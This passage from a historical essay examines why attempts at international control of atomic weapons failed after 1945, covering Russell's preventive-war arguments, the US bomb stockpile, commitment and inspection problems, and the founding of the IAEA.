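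The Peace Ballot suggests that such pressure might have had only a limited effect. After eleven million people voted in it, the British government campaigned in the 1935 election as a supporter of the League. A month later its foreign secretary secretly agreed with France to offer Italy much of Ethiopia, which Italy had invaded. Public anger forced him to resign, but Britain still did not cut off Italy's oil, and Ethiopia fell, although the League was supposed to protect it. Public pressure would probably have had even less effect on Stalin, who did not have to win elections.

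Some later federalists have also argued against going around governments. An opinion article in Common Dreams (2021) argued that any alternative to the United Nations that governments did not accept would be "even more flawed". It recommended a full revision of the UN Charter, which would need the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council.

Usborne lost his seat in 1959 but kept working on the problem. By 1967 he believed that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was ever likely to give up its sovereignty. He instead proposed a federation of the countries outside the American, Soviet and Chinese blocs, strong enough to make all four blocs come to terms. Under his proposal, the United States, the Soviet Union and China would have kept their nuclear weapons.

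## Proposals to impose control by threat or war

In the 1940s, a few people argued that the United States should compel the Soviet Union to accept international control while only the Americans had atomic bombs, which they thought would be quicker than persuasion. Some wanted to threaten war and hoped not to fight it. Others wanted a preventive war, meaning one begun to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. The most famous of them was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for his opposition to the First World War. Scholars still disagree about whether he wanted to threaten war or start one.

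### Russell's argument, 1945 to 1949

Russell had supported the war against Hitler, and he thought another war might be justified if it produced a world government that could prevent later ones. On 1 September 1945 he wrote to a friend that only an American war on Russia within two years, and a world empire based on the atomic bomb, could save the world. He added that he "should not dream of advocating" it, according to Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*.

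Seven weeks later, in an article for the magazine *Cavalcade*, he proposed a similar plan for a confederation of nations under American leadership. He argued that if the Soviet Union still refused to join after it had had time to think, war would be justified, and a pretext "would not be difficult to find". He would accept war only if peaceful persuasion had failed, the war could be won without exhausting the victors, and the new government would be democratic and make later wars less likely. He admitted that the scheme was Utopian, because the United States would also have to give up sovereignty. As a second best, the Americans could keep their monopoly on the bomb and protect any country that promised not to make its own.

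After the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, Russell concentrated on making it accept control of atomic energy. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that a strong alliance should invite Russia to join and threaten war if it refused. He was inclined to think Russia would agree. Einstein's idea of starting a world government without the Soviet Union did not appeal to him because it put off dealing with what he saw as the main obstacle.

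Russell grew less hopeful in 1948, after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia. In March he still recommended a threat but offered no opinion on whether it would work. In April he wrote in the magazine *Horizon* that he expected a war. He ranked an agreement to divide the world into two zones as the best outcome, an early war that America won second, a Russian victory third, and a draw last. He put a Russian victory above a draw because a draw would leave both sides preparing for the next war.

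In May he went further in a private letter to Walter Marseille, an American psychiatrist. He expected a war to ruin Western Europe for centuries, but thought it worth fighting anyway. "Communism must be wiped out", he wrote, and he did not think the Russians would yield without war. From June his public advice was mostly to strengthen Western defences. But on 3 September 1949, less than three weeks before Truman announced the Soviet test, he again urged the West to insist on world government, and to go to war for it if necessary.

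### Threatening war and starting one

In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, Blitz (2002) argues that Russell never publicly advocated preventive war. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect that he may face the death penalty unless he confesses. The officer wants a confession, whereas a prosecutor who asks for the death penalty after the verdict wants an execution. Russell likewise wanted Soviet agreement, and the Soviet government could have avoided war by giving it. The mathematician John von Neumann, by contrast, reportedly asked why anyone would bomb the Russians tomorrow instead of today, and named no terms for calling off the attack.

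In *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, Lackey (1984) thinks the distinction almost disappears when the demand is for a state to give up its sovereignty. Perkins replies that Russell was asking the Soviet Union to give up only its right to arm and make war, and that it could have kept its socialism. This describes Russell's terms fairly, but it does not answer Draper's objection to the federalists that the Soviet rulers could not have survived under a world government.

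Perkins also thinks it matters whether Russell expected the threat to succeed. Blitz disagrees, because Russell preferred peace however unlikely he thought it was. Blitz is right about Russell's motives, but a government that took Russell's advice would have had to consider the likely result. In 1947 Russell was proposing a gamble that he expected to win without fighting, but in the Marseille letter he expected Stalin to refuse the offer, so he was proposing a war.

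The coup in Prague explains the harshness of that letter better than the Soviet blockade of Berlin, which is Blitz's explanation. Soviet troops had begun to interfere with traffic that spring, but they did not cut the land routes until late June.

Lackey reconstructs the reasoning behind Russell's proposals as a comparison of costs. A short war while one side had the bomb would be less terrible than a later war in which both had it. Suppose that the early war would cost *S*, the later one would cost *L* and has a probability *p*, and the Soviet Union would give in to a threat with probability *q*. If either Soviet agreement or an early victory would rule out the later war, threatening is better than waiting when

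(1 − *q*) × *S* < *p* × *L*.

If the early war would do a tenth as much harm as the later one, the threat is worth making even if Moscow is certain to refuse, provided that the chance of the later war is above 10 per cent. If the early war would do half as much harm, that chance has to be above 50 per cent. Russell thought that the later war was almost certain and that the early war would do much less harm, but he had no good evidence for either belief.

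### What Russell said later

The public argument began with a talk Russell gave at Westminster School in London on 20 November 1948. Asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war, he answered that "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in", there were three choices: war before Russia had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. He ruled out submission and said the choice between the other two seemed clear to him. Newspapers reported that he wanted to attack Russia. Nigel Lawson, a schoolboy in the audience who later became chancellor of the exchequer, remembered the talk the same way more than fifty years later.

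Blitz points out that they had dropped the condition, and that Russell had marked those words for italics before the talk was printed. But the talk wasn't printed until January 1949, so he may have added the emphasis because of the row. In the talk, he recommended strengthening the Western alliance so that Russia would see it could not win.

A week later Russell correctly denied having urged immediate war. Two weeks before his Nobel lecture in December 1950, the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn him for advocating preventive war. In the lecture, he joked that anyone found advocating it should spend two hours a day in a pool with mechanical sharks. In 1951 he acknowledged in the *New Statesman* that he had once hoped threats might make the Russians accept the Baruch proposal.

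Russell's later accounts were less reliable. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war a Communist invention. Marseille published Russell's May 1948 letter in 1954. When the BBC's John Freeman asked in 1959 whether he had advocated a preventive war, Russell said it was "entirely true" and that he did not repent of it. He then explained that he had meant pressure backed by a willingness to fight, and added that nobody can threaten without being prepared to have his bluff called. That same year he claimed to have completely forgotten his old policy until Marseille reminded him. In his autobiography he mentioned only two statements, both from 1948, and said he had made the suggestion casually.

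Russell had in fact made it repeatedly for more than two years, and had described it in print in 1951. His biographer Ronald Clark thought Russell was hiding an embarrassing period. Blitz thinks he was exasperated and had a poor memory of his own opinions. Perkins suspects he was drawing attention away from the Marseille letter by admitting to a milder position. Perkins's explanation fits best, because Russell's later descriptions of the letter left out his expectation that the Russians would refuse.

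### Burnham, Eliot and the generals

In *The Struggle for the World* (1947), James Burnham, a former Trotskyist who taught philosophy in New York, argued that only a monopoly of atomic weapons could prevent atomic war. Russell hoped for a world government by agreement, but Burnham thought nations would not create a common authority voluntarily. He concluded that either the United States or the Soviet Union would have to hold the monopoly, and he wanted it to be the United States. A treaty signed by Stalin would not have satisfied him. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he called for political subversion to destroy the Communist state and, if that failed, air strikes on Soviet military targets.

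George Eliot, an American military analyst, made the proposal most closely tied to the UN talks. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), he proposed that the United States threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan.

An ultimatum might have made the Soviet Union sign, but the plan would then have taken years to carry out. Every time Soviet officials delayed an inspector or withheld a map of a mine, the Americans would have had to decide whether to repeat the threat. The plan also required the United States to eventually give up the bombs that made the threat believable. It would have had to either keep them to enforce the agreement, which would have confirmed Soviet suspicions about the plan, or give them up and trust a government that had signed under duress.

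Several senior airmen had a simpler reason for favouring force. They wanted to remove a threat to the United States, which did not require any international authority afterwards. Zaidi and Dafoe name Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among those who wanted to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Gentile writes that the idea of a first strike became widespread in postwar military planning, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because it went against the American ideal of never striking first.

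Perkins cites secret plans such as Broiler and Trojan as evidence that the Pentagon advocated surprise attack. The plans are weak evidence, because staff officers prepare plans for wars that nobody has decided to start.

### How many bombs?

Russell assumed that atomic bombs would make a war short. When someone at Westminster School asked how he knew, he said that people who knew had told him. The size of the American stockpile was one of the best-kept secrets of the time. The table gives Lackey's figures for 1945, 1946 and 1948. The 1947 figure comes from *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, by Norris, Cochran and Arkin, which dates it to the end of June. Zaidi and Dafoe date it to the end of the year.

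| Date | American bombs | Proposals and events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1945 | 2 | Russell's article in *Cavalcade* |
| 1946 | 9 | The Baruch Plan |
| June 1947 | 13 | Burnham's book appears that year |
| 1948 | 50 | Russell's letter to Marseille |
| June 1950 | Nearly 300 | Ten months after the first Soviet test |

In September 1945, American air planners asked for at least 123 atomic bombs and ideally 466, but the 1948 stockpile was less than half their minimum. The Soviet Union had its own bombs by the time the United States had enough.

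The early bombs were also hard to use. In the spring of 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled. Norris and colleagues explain that the model that entered production that April was too large and heavy, took a long time to put together and had a weak tail. In an exercise in 1947, nearly half of the Strategic Air Command's bombers failed to take off. In a later mock raid on Dayton, Ohio, no bomber completed its mission as planned. The bombers would also have needed bases closer to the Soviet Union. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*, an early war plan called Pincher depended on forward bases that were not yet available.

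American planners had great difficulty choosing targets in the Soviet Union, where atomic sites were scattered. Carrying out Eliot's threat therefore required the information that the Baruch Plan's survey and inspectors were supposed to provide. Without it, an attack might have delayed the Soviet programme but could not have guaranteed its end.

Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have moved west. It had shrunk from about 500 divisions at the end of the war to 175, but the Western powers had only about 375,000 occupation troops in Germany and Austria and another 400,000 elsewhere in Western Europe, not counting Britain. A 1949 American study, the Harmon report, concluded that even 100 accurately placed atomic bombs would not cripple the Soviet army's ability to advance. Lackey suspects that Stalin might have occupied Western Europe as soon as he received an ultimatum, making hostages of the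 countries Russell wanted to save.

Zaidi and Dafoe roughly estimate, with no clear source, that an early war would have killed millions of Soviets, hundreds of thousands or even millions among America's allies, and tens of thousands of Americans in combat. They expect the Soviet Union would have held Europe for at least a year. If an early war would have been that destructive, Russell's comparison no longer clearly favours a threat. His assumption that winning would rule out a later war was also doubtful, because the victors would have had to occupy or continually inspect a country of 180 million people to keep it from rebuilding its programme.

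### Why no ultimatum came

Even with more bombs, Truman would have had trouble getting support for an ultimatum. Americans wanted their soldiers home. Many officials believed that alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union without war, and the military generally thought that Moscow wanted to avoid war. Kennan, the leading advocate of containment, warned in 1947 that a government facing public threats may be unable to give way without losing prestige, even when giving way would be sensible. An ultimatum was about as public a threat as anyone could make, and Blitz considers it a weakness in Russell's work that he never answered Kennan's argument.

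In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein argues that Truman was also deeply antagonistic to the bomb and associated it with murder. In May 1948, after hearing about new tests in the Pacific, Truman said that if Stalin could see one of the explosions "there wouldn't be any question about another war", according to an extract at CrimeReads. He was hoping that the sight of the bomb would deter Stalin, not planning to use it on him.

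The fullest official rejection of preventive war came only after the monopoly had ended, in NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy from April 1950 that called for a large military build-up instead. Blitz quotes its reasons. A surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, and responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive". Many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the United States had honestly tried to reach a peaceful settlement. It would also be difficult to create a satisfactory international order after such a war. This last reason applied directly to Russell's plan, since the early war he contemplated was worth fighting only if people accepted the government that followed it.

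Public talk of preventive war increased in 1950, even though the Soviet Union already had the bomb. That summer Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said that the United States should consider "a war of aggression for peace". The Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson for making a similar proposal. Time's *Background For War* noted that Truman had stopped officials from discussing preventive war, but that ordinary Americans still did. In a broadcast on 1 September, Truman called it a weapon of dictators.

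Zaidi and Dafoe write that Truman briefly considered a preventive strike in 1953, after the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test. He cannot have done so as president, because he left office in January and the test took place in August. Their source, Buhite and Hamel's *War for Peace* (1990), covers 1945 to 1955, so they may have confused him with his successor, Eisenhower. In September 1953 Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of an indefinite arms race might force the country to consider whether it had a duty to start a war at the best moment. He did not pursue the idea, and by early 1955 his administration's basic security policy explicitly rejected preventive war.

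Russell's version would have required even more of Americans than the generals', because they would have had to fight the Soviet Union to establish a world authority and then obey it themselves. In 1949 and 1950, Congress would not pass even a non-binding resolution in favour of such an authority.

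## Why none of the routes worked

The table compares the main attempts. It lists the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan as one proposal because both would have transferred nearly the same powers to an international authority.

| Attempt | Power that would move, and to whom | Who would enforce | How supporters sought consent | What the main objector stood to lose | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
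| Stimson's direct approach, 1945 | A say over the use of American bombs, to Britain and the Soviet Union | Nobody; it relied on good faith | Private talks with Moscow | American officials: their lead, with no inspectors in return | Truman took the matter to the United Nations instead |
| Acheson–Lilienthal Report and Baruch Plan, 1946 | Dangerous atomic work, to an international authority | In Baruch's version, the Security Council without a veto | Talks in the UNAEC | Soviet Union: its bomb programme, its secrecy and its veto | The talks stopped in 1949 |
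| Gromyko's plans, 1946–47 | The right to have atomic weapons, at first to nobody, later with international inspectors | National courts, and the Security Council with the veto | Talks in the UNAEC | United States: its bombs, with no reliable way to detect Soviet ones | The majority kept to its own plan |
| United World Federalists | Armies and the power to make law against war, to a federal United Nations | World police and courts | Resolutions in Congress and the states | Soviet Union: its army and its closed political system | Congress never passed the resolution |
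| Chicago constitution and peoples' convention | Armies and, in the Chicago draft, some taxes, borders and immigration, to a world republic | The republic's own forces | A published draft; elections that no state had called | Every government: its authority at home | No country ratified a constitution |
| Ultimatum or preventive war | The Soviet right to arm, to a world authority or the United States | American bombers | Threats | Soviet Union: its independence, and perhaps millions of lives | Truman issued no ultimatum |

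Every route depended on Washington, Moscow or both. Even if the federalists had won over Congress, they would still have needed Stalin's agreement. The delegates at Geneva tried to do without governments, but nobody had to obey them. Even a preventive war needed an American president to order it. None of the attempts had an enforcer that could overrule a great power, unless that power had already disarmed.

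The proposals differed most in how much they required of national governments, but requiring less did not make them more acceptable. Gromyko's first treaty would have required the least, and the Americans refused it because nobody could check whether the Soviet Union was keeping it. A world federation would have given more protection, but both countries would have had to give up their armies.

### Stalin's bomb

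The simplest explanation is that Stalin was determined to have a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe write that he did not appear to fear the bomb's destructive power or an arms race. He thought he could catch up, or compensate with a larger army, and he saw scientific exchange as a way to extract American knowledge. One historian they cite estimates that the Soviet programme cost more in absolute terms than the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union paid for it while rebuilding after the German invasion.

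If nothing could have changed Stalin's mind about building a bomb, his determination is enough to explain why the UN talks failed. But if Gromyko's later explanation was right, that determination depended partly on expecting Truman to keep the American bomb. Stalin's behavior in 1946 doesn't settle the question, because a ruler who wanted a bomb because a rival had one would have acted the same way as a ruler who wanted one regardless. The United States never offered to disarm early, so nobody found out whether such an offer would have changed his mind.

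Stalin also played no part in some of the failures. Congress did not pass the federalists' resolution, and the State Department opposed a union with Britain and Canada.

### What the Americans expected

Many American officials were unwilling to give up the bomb. They needed it to offset the Soviet army after their own soldiers had gone home, and they hoped it would give them influence in negotiations. They also saw little danger in an arms race, because they expected to win it. In January 1946 Groves told Congress that the United States had to choose either an enforceable agreement to outlaw atomic weapons or "exclusive supremacy" for itself and its dependable allies.

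From November 1945 Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it took less than four. He had a low opinion of Soviet industry, which he compared in 1948 to an oxcart beside America's automobile. He was also trying to corner the world's uranium through the Combined Development Trust, an agency that bought ore for the United States and Britain wherever it could. In September 1944 he predicted that the Trust could control 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, and in December 1945 he claimed that it controlled 97 per cent of world uranium output. He thought the Soviet Union had only poor ore, and that using it quickly would take a "revolution in extraction techniques".

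The 97 per cent covered existing production, not deposits nobody had yet looked for. The Soviet Union opened mines in eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia and worked its own low-grade ore. But few people could have pointed out the weakness in Groves's reasoning, because he treated the purchases as a state secret and did not explain that his estimate depended on them. In late 1944 and early 1945, Bush, Conant and Szilard all believed that the Soviet Union could get good ore and build a bomb fairly quickly. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the rules that kept each part of the Manhattan Project ignorant of the others prevented a proper debate. Groves could win an argument by pointing out that his opponents had not seen the secret information.

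Secrecy continued to distort American estimates after the war. Gallagher notes in the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* that Groves controlled atomic intelligence and that his biases might have influenced its analyses. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* describes how analysts failed to consider what their own agency's spies had learned about eastern Germany's production of purified calcium, which the Soviets needed to make uranium metal. Three days before Truman announced the Soviet test, these analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. According to War on the Rocks, Truman had thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement.

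The belief that the Soviet Union could not afford a bomb was just as weak. Carl Shulman, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, points out that the Soviet economy's output in a single year was roughly fourteen times the total cost of the Manhattan Project.

The effect of Groves's estimate on the negotiations is easy to exaggerate, because officials also had shorter estimates. Acheson's committee had considered a country that could build a bomb in five years. An official estimate of 31 October 1946, which the CIA has since published, put the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Baruch did not soften his terms in the two months that followed.

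A correct forecast might not have led to an agreement either. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* calls predictions of when other countries would get the bomb a crucial driver of policy in these years. But the belief that time was short led Bush and Conant to seek international control, and Russell and several generals to favour threats or an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe think a more alarming estimate would have made a preventive strike more likely.

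The spy scandal of February 1946 made American officials still less willing to take risks. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected the previous September with evidence of a spy ring. The story reached the American press in February, while Lilienthal's consultants were at work. Groves may have leaked it, though some historians suspect the FBI. The news increased support for military control of atomic energy at home, and public and official support for international control fell. Rumours that a congressional committee would investigate the Oak Ridge scientists made some of them more cautious too.

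The scandal strengthened the people who talked about protecting "the secret", although it was evidence that the secret was already getting out. Groves later played down the importance of the spying. Historians disagree about how much the scandal changed American policy towards the Soviet Union, and the government still went ahead with its proposals to the United Nations.

American reluctance explains why Baruch's terms were so cautious. It may also have been enough to prevent agreement on any terms, since his advisers had not decided whether to give up the bombs. But because the Soviet Union refused first, the United States never had to make that decision.

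### Who goes first

Even if both governments had sincerely wanted an agreement, they would have had to agree on who acted first. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep its part after the other side has acted. Baruch's order of stages made the Soviet Union rely on such a promise, and Gromyko's made the United States rely on one. Zaidi and Dafoe call the American option of stopping partway a "hidden U.S. veto". Wallace had complained about the same advantage in his card game comparison.

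Governments can sometimes get around a commitment problem by splitting the exchange into small steps. Two countries with a thousand bombs each could scrap ten at a time, and neither would gain much by stopping. The exchange proposed in 1946 was hard to split. Once foreign geologists had mapped the Soviet uranium deposits, the Soviet Union could not take that information back. The first Soviet bomb would have changed the balance of power far more than the hundredth. American engineers who had dismantled every bomb would still have known how to make more.

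The two governments could also have let an umpire decide when each stage was complete, but they did not agree on one they both trusted. Skobeltsyn, the physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any control organisation to be "in reality, probably… American".

The problem was known at the time. When *Pravda* first attacked the Baruch Plan in detail, it asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process. But the talks stalled over the veto and inspection, so the negotiators made little effort to solve a problem they would have faced later if they had settled everything else.

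World federation had a commitment problem of its own. A world police force could protect disarmed nations only if it was stronger than any of them, but it could not become stronger until they had disarmed.

### When inspection is dangerous

Inspections often fail to solve this problem, even though a government that is keeping its promises could let others come and look. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why. Countries spent about 2.2 per cent of world output on weapons in 2016 to improve their position in disputes. Two rivals could instead agree to the settlement that an arms race would lead to and save the cost of the race. The usual explanation for why they do not is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. But a government can remove that fear by admitting inspectors, so it must have some reason not to want them.

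Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors checking whether a state is cheating may also learn where its bases are, how it guards them and which weapons it lacks. The inspectors' governments could use this information in a war. This is the transparency–security trade-off, in which inspection open enough to prove compliance may also expose the inspected state to attack or subversion.

They set this out in a model of two states. One can try to build new weapons in secret. The other can offer it concessions not to, or can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. The state that might arm chooses whether to admit inspectors. An agreement that depends on inspection has to satisfy two requirements:

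- **Transparency.** The chance of detection must be high enough that the host would rather comply than cheat.
- **Security.** The inspectors must not learn so much that their own government would rather attack, or build up its forces, than keep the agreement.

If verifying compliance requires more openness than security allows, the two states cannot reach an agreement based on inspection. They can still agree to limit weapons that outsiders can monitor without the host state's help.

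Coe and Vaynman also show that, in their model, an agreement would always be possible if inspectors learned nothing except whether the host was cheating, no matter how tempting it was to cheat or how slowly the other state could react. With perfect inspection, the other state would know about any cheating at once and would be no worse off than if it had never signed. This result depends on perfect inspection, and in 1946 the UNAEC thought that even full access would not let inspectors account for all the material in a separation plant.

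#### An invented example

The following numbers are invented and do not measure anything about 1946. Suppose that a host country gains 30 if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. Openness, *t*, runs from 0 (no inspectors) to 1 (inspectors everywhere), and is also the chance of catching a cheat. Cheating does not pay if

30 × (1 − *t*) ≤ 20 × *t*,

which means that *t* must be at least 30/(30 + 20), or 0.6.

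The agreement is worth 25 to the host, but letting inspectors see its secrets does it 100*t*² of harm. The harm rises faster than *t* because the host shows its least sensitive sites first. The host will accept inspection only if the harm is no more than 25, so *t* can be at most 0.5. The other side needs *t* to be at least 0.6, so there is no deal, even if the host does not intend to cheat.

If the penalty for cheating rises from 20 to 40, the necessary openness falls to 30/(30 + 40), or about 0.43, and any level between 0.43 and 0.5 satisfies both sides. Heavier punishment can therefore make up for weaker inspection, but only if the host believes the punishment will come.

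The best argument for Baruch's insistence on punishment is that the Atomic Development Authority could have managed with fewer inspectors if the Soviet Union had been certain that violations would bring a terrible penalty. But the penalty might have meant fighting a country with a much larger army, and Stalin had good reason to doubt that the Americans would go to war over a blocked inspection.

A heavy penalty is also dangerous for an honest country if the judges make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly convict an honest host one time in ten. With a penalty of 40, the host loses 4 on average, so the agreement is worth only 21 to it and it will accept openness only up to about 0.46. Honesty is also less rewarding, so the openness needed to deter cheating rises to about 0.49. This is more than the host will accept, so there is again no deal. Soviet officials expected most of the judges to be their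 opponents, and probably thought the chance of a wrongful conviction was higher than one in ten.

#### Does this fit 1946?

Coe and Vaynman's cases do not include the Baruch Plan, but they do include the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had good reason to fear inspectors. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who investigated it would learn how to get at him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding something, and the United States invaded in 2003.

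Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain did not want inspectors. Its stocks of war material had run so low that the head of its navy worried inspections would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard".

Zaidi and Dafoe apply the argument to 1946. American planners did not know where the Soviet atomic plants were, and international inspectors would have had to find them. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspection that would have given the United States enough information without the Soviet Union seeing it as a threat to its existence. The Soviet government also had a political reason to keep foreigners out, since openness could have weakened its hold on its people.

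The Soviet proposals of 1947 fit the example well, because the most openness Gromyko offered fell short of the minimum the majority would accept.

But Stalin would have made much the same offer if he had wanted only to protect his bomb programme. The Iraqi case shows how hard it is to tell a government hiding weapons from one afraid of attack, and Stalin's government was probably both. The published cables between Stalin and Molotov do not settle whether protecting the programme was his only aim.

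Even so, the trade-off mattered apart from Stalin's personality, because a more trusting Soviet leader would still have had to worry about what a later American president might do with a map of Soviet atomic plants. Americans also worried about their own secrets. A 1951 CIA study warned that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviets to hide things but would increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US".

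### Mistakes in Washington

Some of the failure looks like bad management. In November 1945 Bush complained to Stimson that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized or so irregular". When the cabinet discussed Stimson's proposal that September, some thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. Byrnes left sceptical members of Congress out of his planning, and they worked against him. At Moscow in December he left passages about stages out of the American proposal and had to put them back, which annoyed Truman. By then Truman had committed the United States to international control without getting anything in return, which the historian John Lewis Gaddis thinks weakened its bargaining position.

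Truman soon regretted choosing Baruch, who stressed the veto so heavily in public that he left himself little room to compromise on it. Wu faults the Americans for relying too much on a technical plan and giving too little attention to what the Soviet Union required.

These mistakes made agreement less likely, but it was already unlikely. Even the best-run part of the process, the two months in which Lilienthal's consultants wrote their report, produced a plan that would have opened Soviet mines while the Americans kept their bombs. A better negotiator might have dropped the demand about the veto and reached the question of stages sooner, but he would still have had to resolve it.

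Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic politics is usually a secondary obstacle to arms control. They reason that hawks object because they expect the other side to cheat, so thorough inspection would answer the objection if the other side could safely allow it. This fits some of Baruch's critics, but not the officials who valued the American atomic monopoly for the influence they thought it gave them. Those officials would have wanted to keep American bombs even if perfect inspection had proved that the Soviet Union had none.

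### Was there a missed chance?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause, so removing any one would not have produced an agreement. They doubt that clearer and better-informed policy would have been enough.

Other writers think different leaders could have succeeded. The filmmaker Oliver Stone, in a 2012 documentary series and a book with the historian Peter Kuznick, claimed that there would have been no Cold War if Wallace had remained vice-president and succeeded Roosevelt. Steil discusses this claim in *Was the Cold War Inevitable?*. Wallace would probably have offered Moscow a definite timetable, and might have stopped making bombs during the talks. But a treaty would still have needed Stalin's signature and the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

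A more modest case for a missed chance rests on a change in the Soviet position. Gromyko had begun to accept international inspection by December, so *The Manhattan Project* is not quite right that neither side "budged an inch" in the six months after Baruch's speech. Gromyko may have shifted only for propaganda. The Americans could have learned more by offering something in return, such as a pause in bomb production, but they never did.

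Zaidi and Dafoe list five "distant counterfactuals", changes to history large enough that they might have led to international control.

**The Soviet Union accepts a junior position.** One historian speculates that the Soviet Union might have done this if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945. His successors might have wanted a bomb less, but the order of the plan's stages would still have put them at risk. When Stalin did die, in 1953, the arms race continued, although by then both countries had bombs, so the choice was different. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) gives the scenario some support. According to New Books Network, she argues that the uncertainty after a change of leader can make arms control possible.

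**The two countries have fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia.** This is the most promising of the five because it would have eased several problems at once. Each government would have had less reason to exploit what its inspectors learned or to break its promises halfway through. But friendship did not guarantee cooperation. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off even Britain, America's closest ally, from American atomic information, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

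If the two countries had been equally strong, they could have disarmed in matching steps. But inspectors would have had to look for hidden Soviet bombs as well as hidden factories, and the UNAEC had concluded that bombs were the hardest thing to find. In one respect 1946 was a better time to start, because only the United States had bombs.

If leaders had cared much more about the long-term danger of an arms race, both governments might have been willing to accept more risk. In the invented example, if the agreement were worth more than 36 to the host instead of 25, the host would accept the openness of 0.6 that the other side needs. But as Bohr's experience shows, leaders who were concerned about the future would still have needed to work out how to arrange the stages.

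The United States was short of bombs and of information about targets, which would have made it hard to stop the Soviet programme by force. Even a successful attack would not have been control by agreement.

Zaidi and Dafoe are probably right that no small change would have produced a working agreement. But calling the failure "overdetermined" suggests several independent causes, and these causes were closely connected, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge. Stalin wanted a bomb partly because he did not expect the Americans to give up theirs. American officials put off disarmament partly because they could not see inside the Soviet Union, and Stalin would not let them look partly because the Americans had bombs. A change in one of these might have weakened the others, so an agreement was somewhat less hopeless than the number of obstacles suggests, though still unlikely.

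We cannot tell from this evidence how unlikely success was. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode amounts to a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. The six rows of the table are not independent, since they all involve the same two rivals and the same weapon within about five years. If Stalin's character was the decisive cause, it affected nearly every row.

The Baruch Plan is a single case, but it disproves the claim that no government would ever offer to place its most powerful weapon under international control, because the United States did so while nobody else had one. The records also show what officials feared, which estimates they believed and at what stage of the process each side put its own sacrifice, but they cannot show how often such offers fail. Coe and Vaynman have more evidence, because the arms races they study account for almost 40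 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But they chose those cases partly for their variety, not at random, and evidence that inspection was too dangerous for Iraq or interwar Britain does not prove that this danger was the main reason Stalin refused.

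## What narrower nuclear controls achieved afterwards

In the eighty years since the atomic scientists published their 1946 paperback *One World or None*, nations have neither formed a world government nor fought an atomic war, which Einstein and many federalists saw as almost the only possible outcomes in the long run. Governments instead set up controls that required much less of them than the Baruch Plan would have. The two most important are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968.

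### Eisenhower's fuel bank

In December 1953 Eisenhower proposed to the General Assembly that the United States, the Soviet Union and other governments give some of their fissionable material to a new agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful use. This would gradually reduce the stocks available for bombs. Because no government would have to open its whole country to inspectors, Eisenhower hoped to avoid the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with any attempt to set up such inspections.

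Small matching steps were one way around the commitment problem, but the uranium pledges countries made were too small to matter. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. The Soviet pledge was roughly the amount in the Hiroshima bomb. Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960. Fischer, who helped negotiate the agency's founding Statute, thought nothing would have persuaded the Soviet Union to give up much of a material it was still short of.

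The IAEA's Statute retains parts of the plan for an Atomic Development Authority. The agency may own plants, and it must spread any material it stores around the world so that no region holds too much. It can require a country to deposit surplus plutonium from projects under its supervision, but must return it promptly for peaceful use when the country asks. The Statute also requires the agency to respect "the sovereign rights of States". In practice, the agency never became a bank for nuclear material. Fischer recalled in the IAEA's bulletin that there would have been few customers, and that in 1957 the agency had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard".

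Safeguards are the accounts, measurements and inspections that the agency uses to check that nobody is diverting material to bombs. At first they covered only particular plants or supplies of fuel, so a country could accept inspectors at one reactor and run another without them.

### The bargain of 1968

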